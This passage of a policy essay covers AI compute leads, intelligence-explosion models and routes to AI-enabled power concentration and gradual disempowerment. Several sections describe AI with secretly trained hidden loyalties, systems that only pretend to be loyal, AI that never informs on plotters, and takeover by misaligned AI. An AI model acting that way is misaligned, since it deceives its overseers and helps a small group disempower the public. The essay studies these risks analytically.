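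Copies also tend to duplicate one another's work, and two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Trammell adds that copies of one model share its biases, so a thousand of them may overlook the same thing. AI workers do have some advantages in coordination, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their records without a training period. He therefore expects a large one-time gain in how many can usefully work together, followed by limits that hardly anyone has measured.

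These diminishing returns affect research more than routine work. A tax office with twice as many clerks can process about twice as many filings, and a police force with twice as many analysts can read about twice as many messages. Solving Trammell's problem therefore matters less for running a large administration without hiring anyone than for inventing new weapons.

Slow adoption and law also delay deployment. An OpenAI study described in Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) found that even workers with highly automatable jobs, such as bookkeepers, were using AI for only a fraction of what it could theoretically do. However, in an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 people, one in five American workers said that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. Customers and employees can slow adoption where they have a say, but a company that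 keeps its AI workers for its own projects needs far less of their agreement.

Legal limits on deploying AI constrain companies more than governments. A hospital can't replace its doctors with software if the law requires a licensed doctor to prescribe, and a company that ignores the rule risks its business. A government that directed the use of AI computing power could change the rule or decline to enforce it against itself.

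## Whether a compute advantage becomes a lasting lead

A large AI workforce gives its holder less power over others if competitors soon have one just as good. Capability leads are currently small. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers (Stanford HAI, 2026). Under the usual scoring formula, Anthropic's model, the highest of the four, would have beaten OpenAI's, the lowest, only about 53% of the time.

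### From three months to thirty

Small leads could still become large ones. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. She argues that those few months would matter far more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. She gives no figures, but the calculation is simple:

capability gap = lead in calendar time × speed-up in research

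If AI progress becomes ten times faster, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace, roughly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Cotra thinks a company that is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would have a good chance of quickly developing AI vastly more powerful than its competitors', perhaps powerful enough to threaten a state.

The gap takes time to open and could close again. When the leader first speeds up, it is only three months ahead. Three months later, it has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old rate, and the follower's research is just starting to speed up. Both then progress at the same rate, so the gap stays at 30 months while fast progress lasts. If the leader runs out of improvements and returns to the old pace, the follower closes most of the gap within another three months. To make its lead last, the leader has to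 use its better AI to get something that competitors can't get three months later, such as most of the world's chips.

A full year of AI progress at ten times the old pace looks unlikely, based on estimates by Davidson and Houlden in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought. They considered a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without any additional chips. They thought it would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but gave only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At three times the old pace, a three-month lead would still equal nine months of progress at the old pace.

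### The compute bottleneck

A software intelligence explosion has to overcome diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder to make as research advances. Progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, and slows if it less than doubles it. In the first case, the better software supplies more than enough AI labour for the next doubling. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

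A shortage of chips could still stop it. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines this objection using a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

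Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can substitute for compute. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the labour term disappears and output can never exceed:

maximum Y = a^(1/ρ) × K

The table sets a at 0.5, as Davidson does, and measures pace as a multiple of today's. Compute stays fixed.

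| ρ | Pace with 100 times the research labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | None |

The tenfold speed-up in the example above is impossible if ρ is −0.4, and requires about 800 times today's research labour if ρ is −0.2. The maximum speed-up also depends heavily on a. When ρ is −0.4, the maximum is about 20-fold if a is 0.3, but only 2.4-fold if a is 0.7.

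The ceiling is proportional to K, so a tight bottleneck ties each developer's pace to its share of the compute. Suppose a large developer has four times the compute and four times the research labour of a small one, so their paces are 4 and 1. The small developer then discovers algorithms that multiply its research labour by 100, and keeps them secret. Its pace rises to 7.7 if ρ is −0.1, which puts it ahead, but only to 2.0 if ρ is −1. If ρ is −0.5, even unlimited labour could at most bring it level with the large developer.

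If compute tightly limits AI research, an intelligence explosion is less likely, but chips do more to decide who leads. The leader can't pull far ahead in a few months, and a competitor with much less compute can't overtake it through better ideas. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so with equally good methods and the same fraction spent on research, it would progress about 1.5 times as fast. If compute is a looser bottleneck, algorithms matter more, but compute still matters because automated researchers also run on chips. A developer with four times its rival's compute can run four times as many automated researchers if it learns the rival's algorithms.

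### How tight the bottleneck is

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI had used an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these numbers. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips, so the scarce input can grow even if the number of chips doesn't.

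A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that training runs grew faster than the supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply, but the number of researchers also grew over that decade, which may have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so the bottleneck would matter little at first and a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year.

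Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck at AI companies themselves. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of research compute to staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means there is no ceiling. Their simplest model gave 2.58. When they accounted for experiments having to grow with frontier models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

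The two results cover almost the whole range of possibilities, and they rest on only 27 yearly observations. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio is doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The direct evidence therefore doesn't yet show whether the bottleneck is tight or loose.

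### Signs of acceleration

AI already does a lot of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that sometimes write entire files. According to a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August.

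Heavy use of AI to write code doesn't mean that research is going much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code had taken half a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only twice as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how large the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. In simplified form, their condition is:

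return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 when algorithmic progress is measured in units of 2.7-fold efficiency gains. Each extra index point must therefore make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

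Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. But the effect probably grew over the period, so this average may understate the most recent gains.

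The threshold is also sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That figure would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers called their calibration "very loose". They did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

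The newest estimate also depends on the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways better AI helps research: doing a larger share of the tasks, and doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. An explosion needs both, because the tasks AI can't do would hold up research even if it became more efficient at the rest, and learning new tasks without becoming more efficient would spread the same chips over more tasks. Each kind of progress needs a return above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide intervals that reach below 1 for both.

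An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, and including them would probably lower the 49%. The result is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' work because Tadepalli asks where recent trends would eventually lead, and they ask whether the feedback is strong enough now.

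A lead could also grow without a self-sustaining explosion. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that AI agents contribute to frontier research but so far find only the easy improvements. If that continues, progress may come in spurts that end when the easy improvements run out. A spurt would open a gap between the leader and its competitors, which would narrow once the competitors had found the same improvements.

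### What would erode a lead

Competitors don't have to repeat the leader's research if they can copy it. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1. The announcement included a graph of performance against inference compute, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also train on a model's answers, hack into the developer's systems or hire its staff.

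Most of these methods would work less well during a fast explosion. If AI does the research, fewer employees know the secrets that a spy or a competitor would want. Anything stolen also goes out of date sooner. If progress is ten times faster, a stolen model that takes a month to put to use is behind by the equivalent of ten months at the old pace, and the four-month lag of open-weight models becomes the equivalent of 40 months. Competitors also can't train on the answers of a company's best model if the company keeps it for internal use, which is one reason Cotra wants to require developers to sell any model they use themselves.

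A developer with few chips may gain less from the leader's methods even if it copies them perfectly, so large holders of compute could keep an advantage without secrecy. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the initial stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, that is a nearly hundredfold gain for developers with huge clusters and a less than eightfold gain for those with small ones. Researchers may have found methods that suit large clusters because they were looking for them, so the pattern might not hold if a shortage of compute made small-scale methods more valuable.

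Rivals that have chips could pool them. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. Under a tight bottleneck, a joint project could therefore progress about 1.6 times as fast as OpenAI. The two companies would have to trust each other with their best methods, and competition authorities might object. Under a loose bottleneck, sharing those methods would help them more than sharing chips.

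A leader can also give up its position by slowing down for safety. The Next Web reports that Anthropic argues a pause by one company would only change who leads. If its competitors keep going, a developer with a three-month lead can pause for at most three months without falling behind.

### Buying more chips

Whitfill and Wu quote Amodei's claim that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. One way to make a lead last is to buy compute. In Davidson's scenario, the first company to automate AI research buys the vast majority of AI compute, either because its demonstrations attract more investment or because its algorithms make each chip more productive. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, a company that bought every new chip for a year would end up with about two-thirds of the total.

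This works even if the software feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues include a separate loop in which better models bring in more money, which pays for the compute and data needed to improve the models further. They note that this loop is already running at individual companies.

A lead of a few months seems too short to gain most of the world's compute through new purchases alone. Competitors have reserved capacity years in advance, and those contracts would protect them from being outbid. Nobody can build a chip factory or a power station in three months, however good their AI is. Chip makers also have a reason to avoid depending on a single customer, and governments would have time to notice. The leader could get there faster if competitors rented it their existing compute, as SpaceX did when it let Anthropic use Colossus 1.

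### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead could also become lasting through economic growth. Under ordinary exponential growth, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that AGI and capable robots would let a country turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

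Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose one country begins with 60% of world output and doesn't trade with the rest of the world. By the time the country's output has grown tenfold, the rest of the world's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the country's share is 86%. When its output has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

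Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow such a bloc, and Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the American share at about 70%. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's gives 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold, because that would put it above 100%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

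No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to learn to make ASML's machines before it could produce advanced chips. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a temporary fall in output, or decouple gradually, if growth was fast enough to make up the loss in weeks or months.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. AI labour is most valuable in combination with factories, materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, so an American system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, leaving both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country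 could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

If a country got far ahead, it might make its position permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever could build in space first might keep an advantage even after others caught up in technology.

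A single company would find all this harder. In Forethought's scenario, it must first gain a monopoly on frontier AI and then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor also automates research. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so a company that somehow acquired $1 trillion would have to double its holdings nine times to overtake it. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, it would have to double them every month. Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need nine years. He later added that the systems available after a software intelligence explosion might achieve much faster growth. He still considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

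## How a few people could seize power

Outgrowing the rest of the world would take years and most of the world's physical capital. Taking over one country from the inside could be much quicker if the people who run its government, or its leading AI company, no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

### What counts as power concentration

Power concentration means that a small group gains the ability to decide for everyone else without effective checks. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow their idea of power from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. A check is effective if someone outside the group can stop or reverse its decisions without its permission, so a right to complain isn't an effective check, and neither is a court whose rulings the group can ignore.

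Stead and Hobbs define "extreme" concentration more narrowly. AI must enable a few actors to acquire power, those actors must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A group that could override everyone but hasn't yet done so meets the broader definition but not theirs. The broader definition is more useful for prevention because it applies while the concentration can still be reversed.

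Three other problems are easy to confuse with power concentration:

- **Market concentration** is about shares of sales or compute. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how few firms there are, but not whether they obey the law. It can still lead to power concentration. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that firms whose models run inside hospitals, banks and public offices start to set rules that governments used to set.
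- **Inequality** is about who has how much. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. It also notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%. A dictator who lived modestly would add little to inequality and a great deal to power concentration.
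- **Takeover by misaligned AI** would leave no human in charge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, puts its chance at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Solving that problem wouldn't solve power concentration. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes, expects that developers who did learn to control such systems would have made them obedient to "a tiny handful of people".

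The last distinction is not always clear in practice. Forethought points out that someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and later lose power to them.

Under this definition, a company can monopolize AI without having concentrated power. Suppose one company sells all the world's AI at a huge profit, but courts can still fine it, break it up or order it to serve a customer it dislikes. The company doesn't have concentrated power as long as it has to obey the courts, but it would if it could choose the judges.

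If an elected government owns all the compute, effective checks remain as long as voters can remove it and the officials who run its data centres would obey a court order against it. These checks are fragile because the government could use the compute to replace those officials. The test is whether a government that lost an election would have to hand over the chips, and regular elections aren't enough evidence that it would. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who works on long-term policy at OpenAI, warns that people can be on their way to disempowerment while they still vote for their representatives.

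Finally, suppose ten equal firms compete with one another and nobody else can restrain them. Their market scores only 1,000 on the index, a tenth of a monopoly's score. But power is still concentrated, because ten chief executives are a small group and no outsider can stop them from doing something they all want, or stop one of them from doing something the other nine don't mind. This concentration may be less permanent than rule by one firm, since the firms could fall out, and outsiders might gain some influence if the rivals needed them as customers or allies.

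### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator can't collect taxes, guard a border and arrest opponents alone. Ball argues that rulers have needed soldiers and police who were willing to serve, and to pay them, rulers have needed taxes from workers who were willing to pay them. He thinks autonomous weapons could remove the need for willing soldiers, and the output of data centres could replace wages as a source of revenue.

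People whose cooperation is needed to seize power can refuse to give it. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely suffer even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation matters as much as the loyalty, because a colonel who would gladly join a successful coup will stay in barracks if he thinks nobody else will join.

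A plot that involves many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose it needs 1,000 people and each of them has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems that never inform on their user replace all but ten of these people, the chance that the plot stays secret rises to about 90%. Real plotters choose accomplices they trust, so their chance with 1,000 people would be better than 1 in 23,000, but needing fewer people would still help them.

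### Three risk factors

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups identifies three ways in which advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence.

**AI loyal to one leader.** According to the report, AI systems are unlikely to obey their leaders blindly by default, because armies and governments would face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. Bad compromises are a greater concern. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under threat from a rival power rushes to deploy robots that will obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. In another, an AI company's management bans its AI engineers from illegal acts but rejects further ethical limits because they would reduce productivity.

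Rules for when a military AI system should refuse orders are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and the system may lack the knowledge to decide who is right. A system that refuses orders it considers illegal could stop a coup, but it could also refuse a lawful order during a war. Present-day military AI avoids this problem by leaving legal judgements to human operators, but full automation would remove those operators.

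A partly automated army could be dangerous too, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the executives of leading AI projects are the most likely to arrange this. Doing it unnoticed would be very difficult today, because researchers can train only basic deception into models and the work takes a lot of technical effort. If AI systems did most of that work, fewer people would have a chance to notice. Detection methods should also improve, but Forethought is concerned that auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to the model and its training data. It doesn't claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one.

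**Exclusive access to decisive capabilities.** A small group might alone have AI that far surpasses human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. If everyone had such AI, people could use it to keep one another in check. Forethought expects there to be fewer frontier projects and fewer people with access inside each one. Safety can be a reason for both. For instance, a company might bar most of its staff, but not its chief executive, from using a dangerous model. Once AI can do the research, the company also has less need to give human researchers access.

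A small group could then have much stronger AI than anyone else realises. When the report came out in April 2025, no law required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. Illinois has since passed a law requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

The risk factors can reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to the best political advice would find it easier to persuade others to put loyal AI in the army.

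All of this assumes AI much more capable than today's, and the dangers from AI loyalty also require armies and governments to deploy it widely. A country that kept people in control of its weapons would block most of the military routes to power in the report, although a group with exclusive access to the AI might still secretly build its own force. But human control would make an army slower, and a government may be reluctant to accept that while a rival automates.

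### Where compute enters

The report is about AI in general, and compute matters much more at some steps than at others.

| Step towards a seizure of power | What compute contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Few projects reach the frontier | High costs exclude smaller developers | Open-weight models that lag too far behind to matter |
| One project stays ahead | The leader can buy more chips | Secrecy, better algorithms, or obstacles for competitors |
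| One person commands a large AI workforce | Senior figures can direct chips to their own projects | Staff and directors who can't or won't object |
| Armies or ministries use AI loyal to one leader | Little, beyond enough to run the systems | Political pressure and badly written rules |
| AI with hidden loyalties spreads | Better AI for the developer than for its auditors | Few human developers and weak audits |

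Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. The group of leading developers was already small in April 2025, when only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. A government might shrink the group further by merging projects into a single national one to pool their compute.

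Control inside a project gets less attention than competition between projects. Senior figures have a large say in how a developer divides its chips among research, training and customers. One per cent of the inference compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would run about 2,600 AI workers on the brain-based estimate. A chief executive who diverted that much wouldn't need to buy any chips, and the electricity bill would hardly change because the same chips would be doing different work. The clearest evidence would be the company's records of which jobs the chips had run. Many engineers can see such records today, but a company that had automated its engineering might have very few people who looked at them.

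Compute concentration therefore contributes most to exclusive access. Spreading compute more widely would do little to prevent AI that is loyal to one leader, because even in a country with dozens of well-supplied developers, the army could train all its robots to put the president's orders first.

### The November 2026 estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

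The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gave superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving, and alignment a 60% chance of being solved if it did, would put the overall probability at about 10%. Power could also become concentrated without superintelligence, which would add to the total.

Heads of government account for most of the risk in these estimates. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader come to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates them lower mainly because a government could notice a company on its territory growing too strong and step in.

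These estimates are one person's judgements, and their ranges are wide. They combine direct guesses with the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Such a model can make guesses consistent with one another, but it doesn't provide evidence that they are right. Its results can also be very sensitive to its inputs. For example, if a route requires four steps, it has a 6% chance of happening if each step has a 50% chance, but a 24% chance if each step has a 70% chance. Few people could say with confidence which input was right.

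*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar complaint about estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, which don't come from the validated forecasting methods policymakers are used to. It applies at least as well to the 23%, because there is no record of how often fewer than 25 people have come to control the world. The ranking of the routes is based on the same guesses as the total, but the reason for ranking companies below governments can be examined without any probabilities.

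### Can a government stop a company?

A government has an advantage over an AI company because data centres are large, fixed in place and dependent on large amounts of electricity. The government can inspect them, tax them, cut off their supplies or send the police to seize them.

Nobody can hide a site that draws a gigawatt, but an inspector at the gate can't tell whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to plan a coup. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in the middle of 2026.

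Taxes do little to restrain a company that keeps its AI workers for its own projects, because labour it doesn't sell brings in no revenue to tax.

Cutting off supplies is more powerful. Without new chips a company falls behind within a year or so, and without electricity its data centre stops at once. Computing in space could weaken the threat of cutting off electricity, because a government couldn't stop satellites by disconnecting them from the local grid. IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026) reports that American regulators authorised SpaceX in November 2026 to deploy up to one million satellites for an orbital computing system. Authorisation doesn't mean that the satellites exist, and SpaceX would still need permission from governments to launch them.

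A government can seize a company as a last resort, and there is a precedent. Gautam Mukunda compares AI developers with the British East India Company in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column. Founded in 1600 as a trading company, the East India Company came to collect taxes, run courts and command an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. It raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. After the Indian uprising of 1857, Britain nationalised the company and took over its lands and army.

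So a state can take power back even from a company with a larger army. But Britain took more than a century to do it, and in the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned the company's shares or received money from it. AI companies have begun to spend on politics too. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent over $29 million on one Democratic congressional primary, although they backed different candidates.

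The American government has so far made little use of its power. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen points out that the accord gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. This restraint was a political choice, and another administration could reverse it.

Dependence on AI would be harder to reverse. Cotra expects that countries will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She argues that every country's military would eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. A government could then still order the power company to cut off its AI supplier's data centres, but doing so might disable its own defences.

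How much this matters depends on whether the government has another supplier. While several American companies are within a few months of one another, the government can cut one off and buy from another. If one company had most of the compute and a long lead, its government would have no good substitute, and the main reason for the low 8% estimate would be much weaker. But the company would first have to reach that position without alarming the government, which could act earlier. A takeover by a company alone looks unlikely for now, mostly because the state still has soldiers, courts and a choice of suppliers.

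### Does the state's hold protect the public?

A government that can stop an AI company can also take over what the company has built. A president who can order the seizure of a data centre on security grounds could use it afterwards, or could threaten seizure until the owner cooperated. A coup by a head of government allied with an AI company would therefore be much easier than a coup by the company alone, because the main obstacle, the head of government, would be taking part. Government power over AI companies lowers the estimated likelihood of a coup by company leaders, but not of one that the head of government joins.

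A tax on data centres limits how rich their owners can become, but, as Ball fears, a state that could fund itself from that tax would depend less on taxing its citizens' work.

Companies sometimes check governments, too. According to Mukunda, Anthropic has been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. The refusal was possible only because the government didn't own the company, but it also meant that a private firm made a decision about national defence without voters' approval.

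In a September 2026 CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Dario Amodei said he worried that a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange. This view is convenient for Amodei, who would lose a great deal if his own government took over Anthropic. But the estimates from Forethought's newsletter also support his concern about governments, since they put most of the risk with heads of government.

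Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a government is still preferable to a company, because a democracy at least starts with courts, elections and a legislature. Corporate governance wasn't designed to control political power, and nobody has tested whether it can. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board did its job, power would belong to the company's largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society.

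This is a good reason to prefer a working democracy to a company, but it is little help in predicting what happens if AI lets the head of that democracy ignore its courts. Public debate often overlooks this problem and focuses on who should own the technology. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs can't be left in charge of what he considers a weapon of mass destruction, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite side. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, warns that the controls people propose for dangerous AI can themselves concentrate power. Ball proposes a balance in which no actor or small group of actors can dominate the rest. He opposes spreading power as thinly as possible because that could let any malicious person harm millions.

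The risk also depends on who within the state can use its power over the companies. If a president can seize a data centre by decree and choose who runs it, the danger remains, but with the president in control instead of the company. The public is safer if a court must approve the seizure and the legislature decides how the chips may be used afterwards. Judges and legislators would also need good AI of their own to assess what the executive told them. In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar recommends giving several branches of government access to the best systems. Even so, a court's order to a president takes effect only if people are willing to carry it out, and a president with a loyal AI workforce could do without their cooperation.

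## How people could lose influence without a seizure of power

Ordinary decisions could take power from most people over decades, as a coup could in a few days, if companies, ministries and customers keep finding it cheaper or quicker to use AI than to deal with a person. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to influence the decisions that govern their lives, whoever or whatever gains that influence. It can happen without anyone intending it and, unlike power concentration, without anyone gaining power.

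Suppose ten thousand rival companies run almost entirely on AI, and any owner who slows down to consult people loses business to the rest. No small group is in charge, so power isn't concentrated. But the public can't change what the companies do, and even the owners can't change much.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. It defines disempowered people as those "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In this account, each AI system can do what its user asked, without plotting or malfunctioning, while institutions as a whole drift away from what people want.

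### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the economy, the state and culture serve people reasonably well. People steer them deliberately, and all three depend on people to keep going, which limits how much they can harm people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Most production is therefore by people and for people. If AI replaces the labour, wages no longer pay for the consumption, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Regulation also favours replacing people with AI, because employers must pay people a minimum wage and social contributions, while few such rules apply to AI. People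 may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes them easier to replace.

In a mild outcome, people would grow richer but direct less and less of the economy, as a rising share of it served AI operations. In a severe outcome, AI companies would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people would be unable to afford necessities even though total output was growing.

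Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public schooling and political rights to the state's need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials, since governments wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. They suggest that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. If a government ran on AI, elections might continue while ministers relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. Citizens might then need their own AI to understand the law.

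Culture depends on people too, because beliefs and customs survive only if someone passes them on. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out. That limit weakens if AI systems produce, spread and consume much of a society's culture. The paper's early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The example is limited because people did most of the spreading, but it shows how AI systems could help keep a cultural pattern alive.

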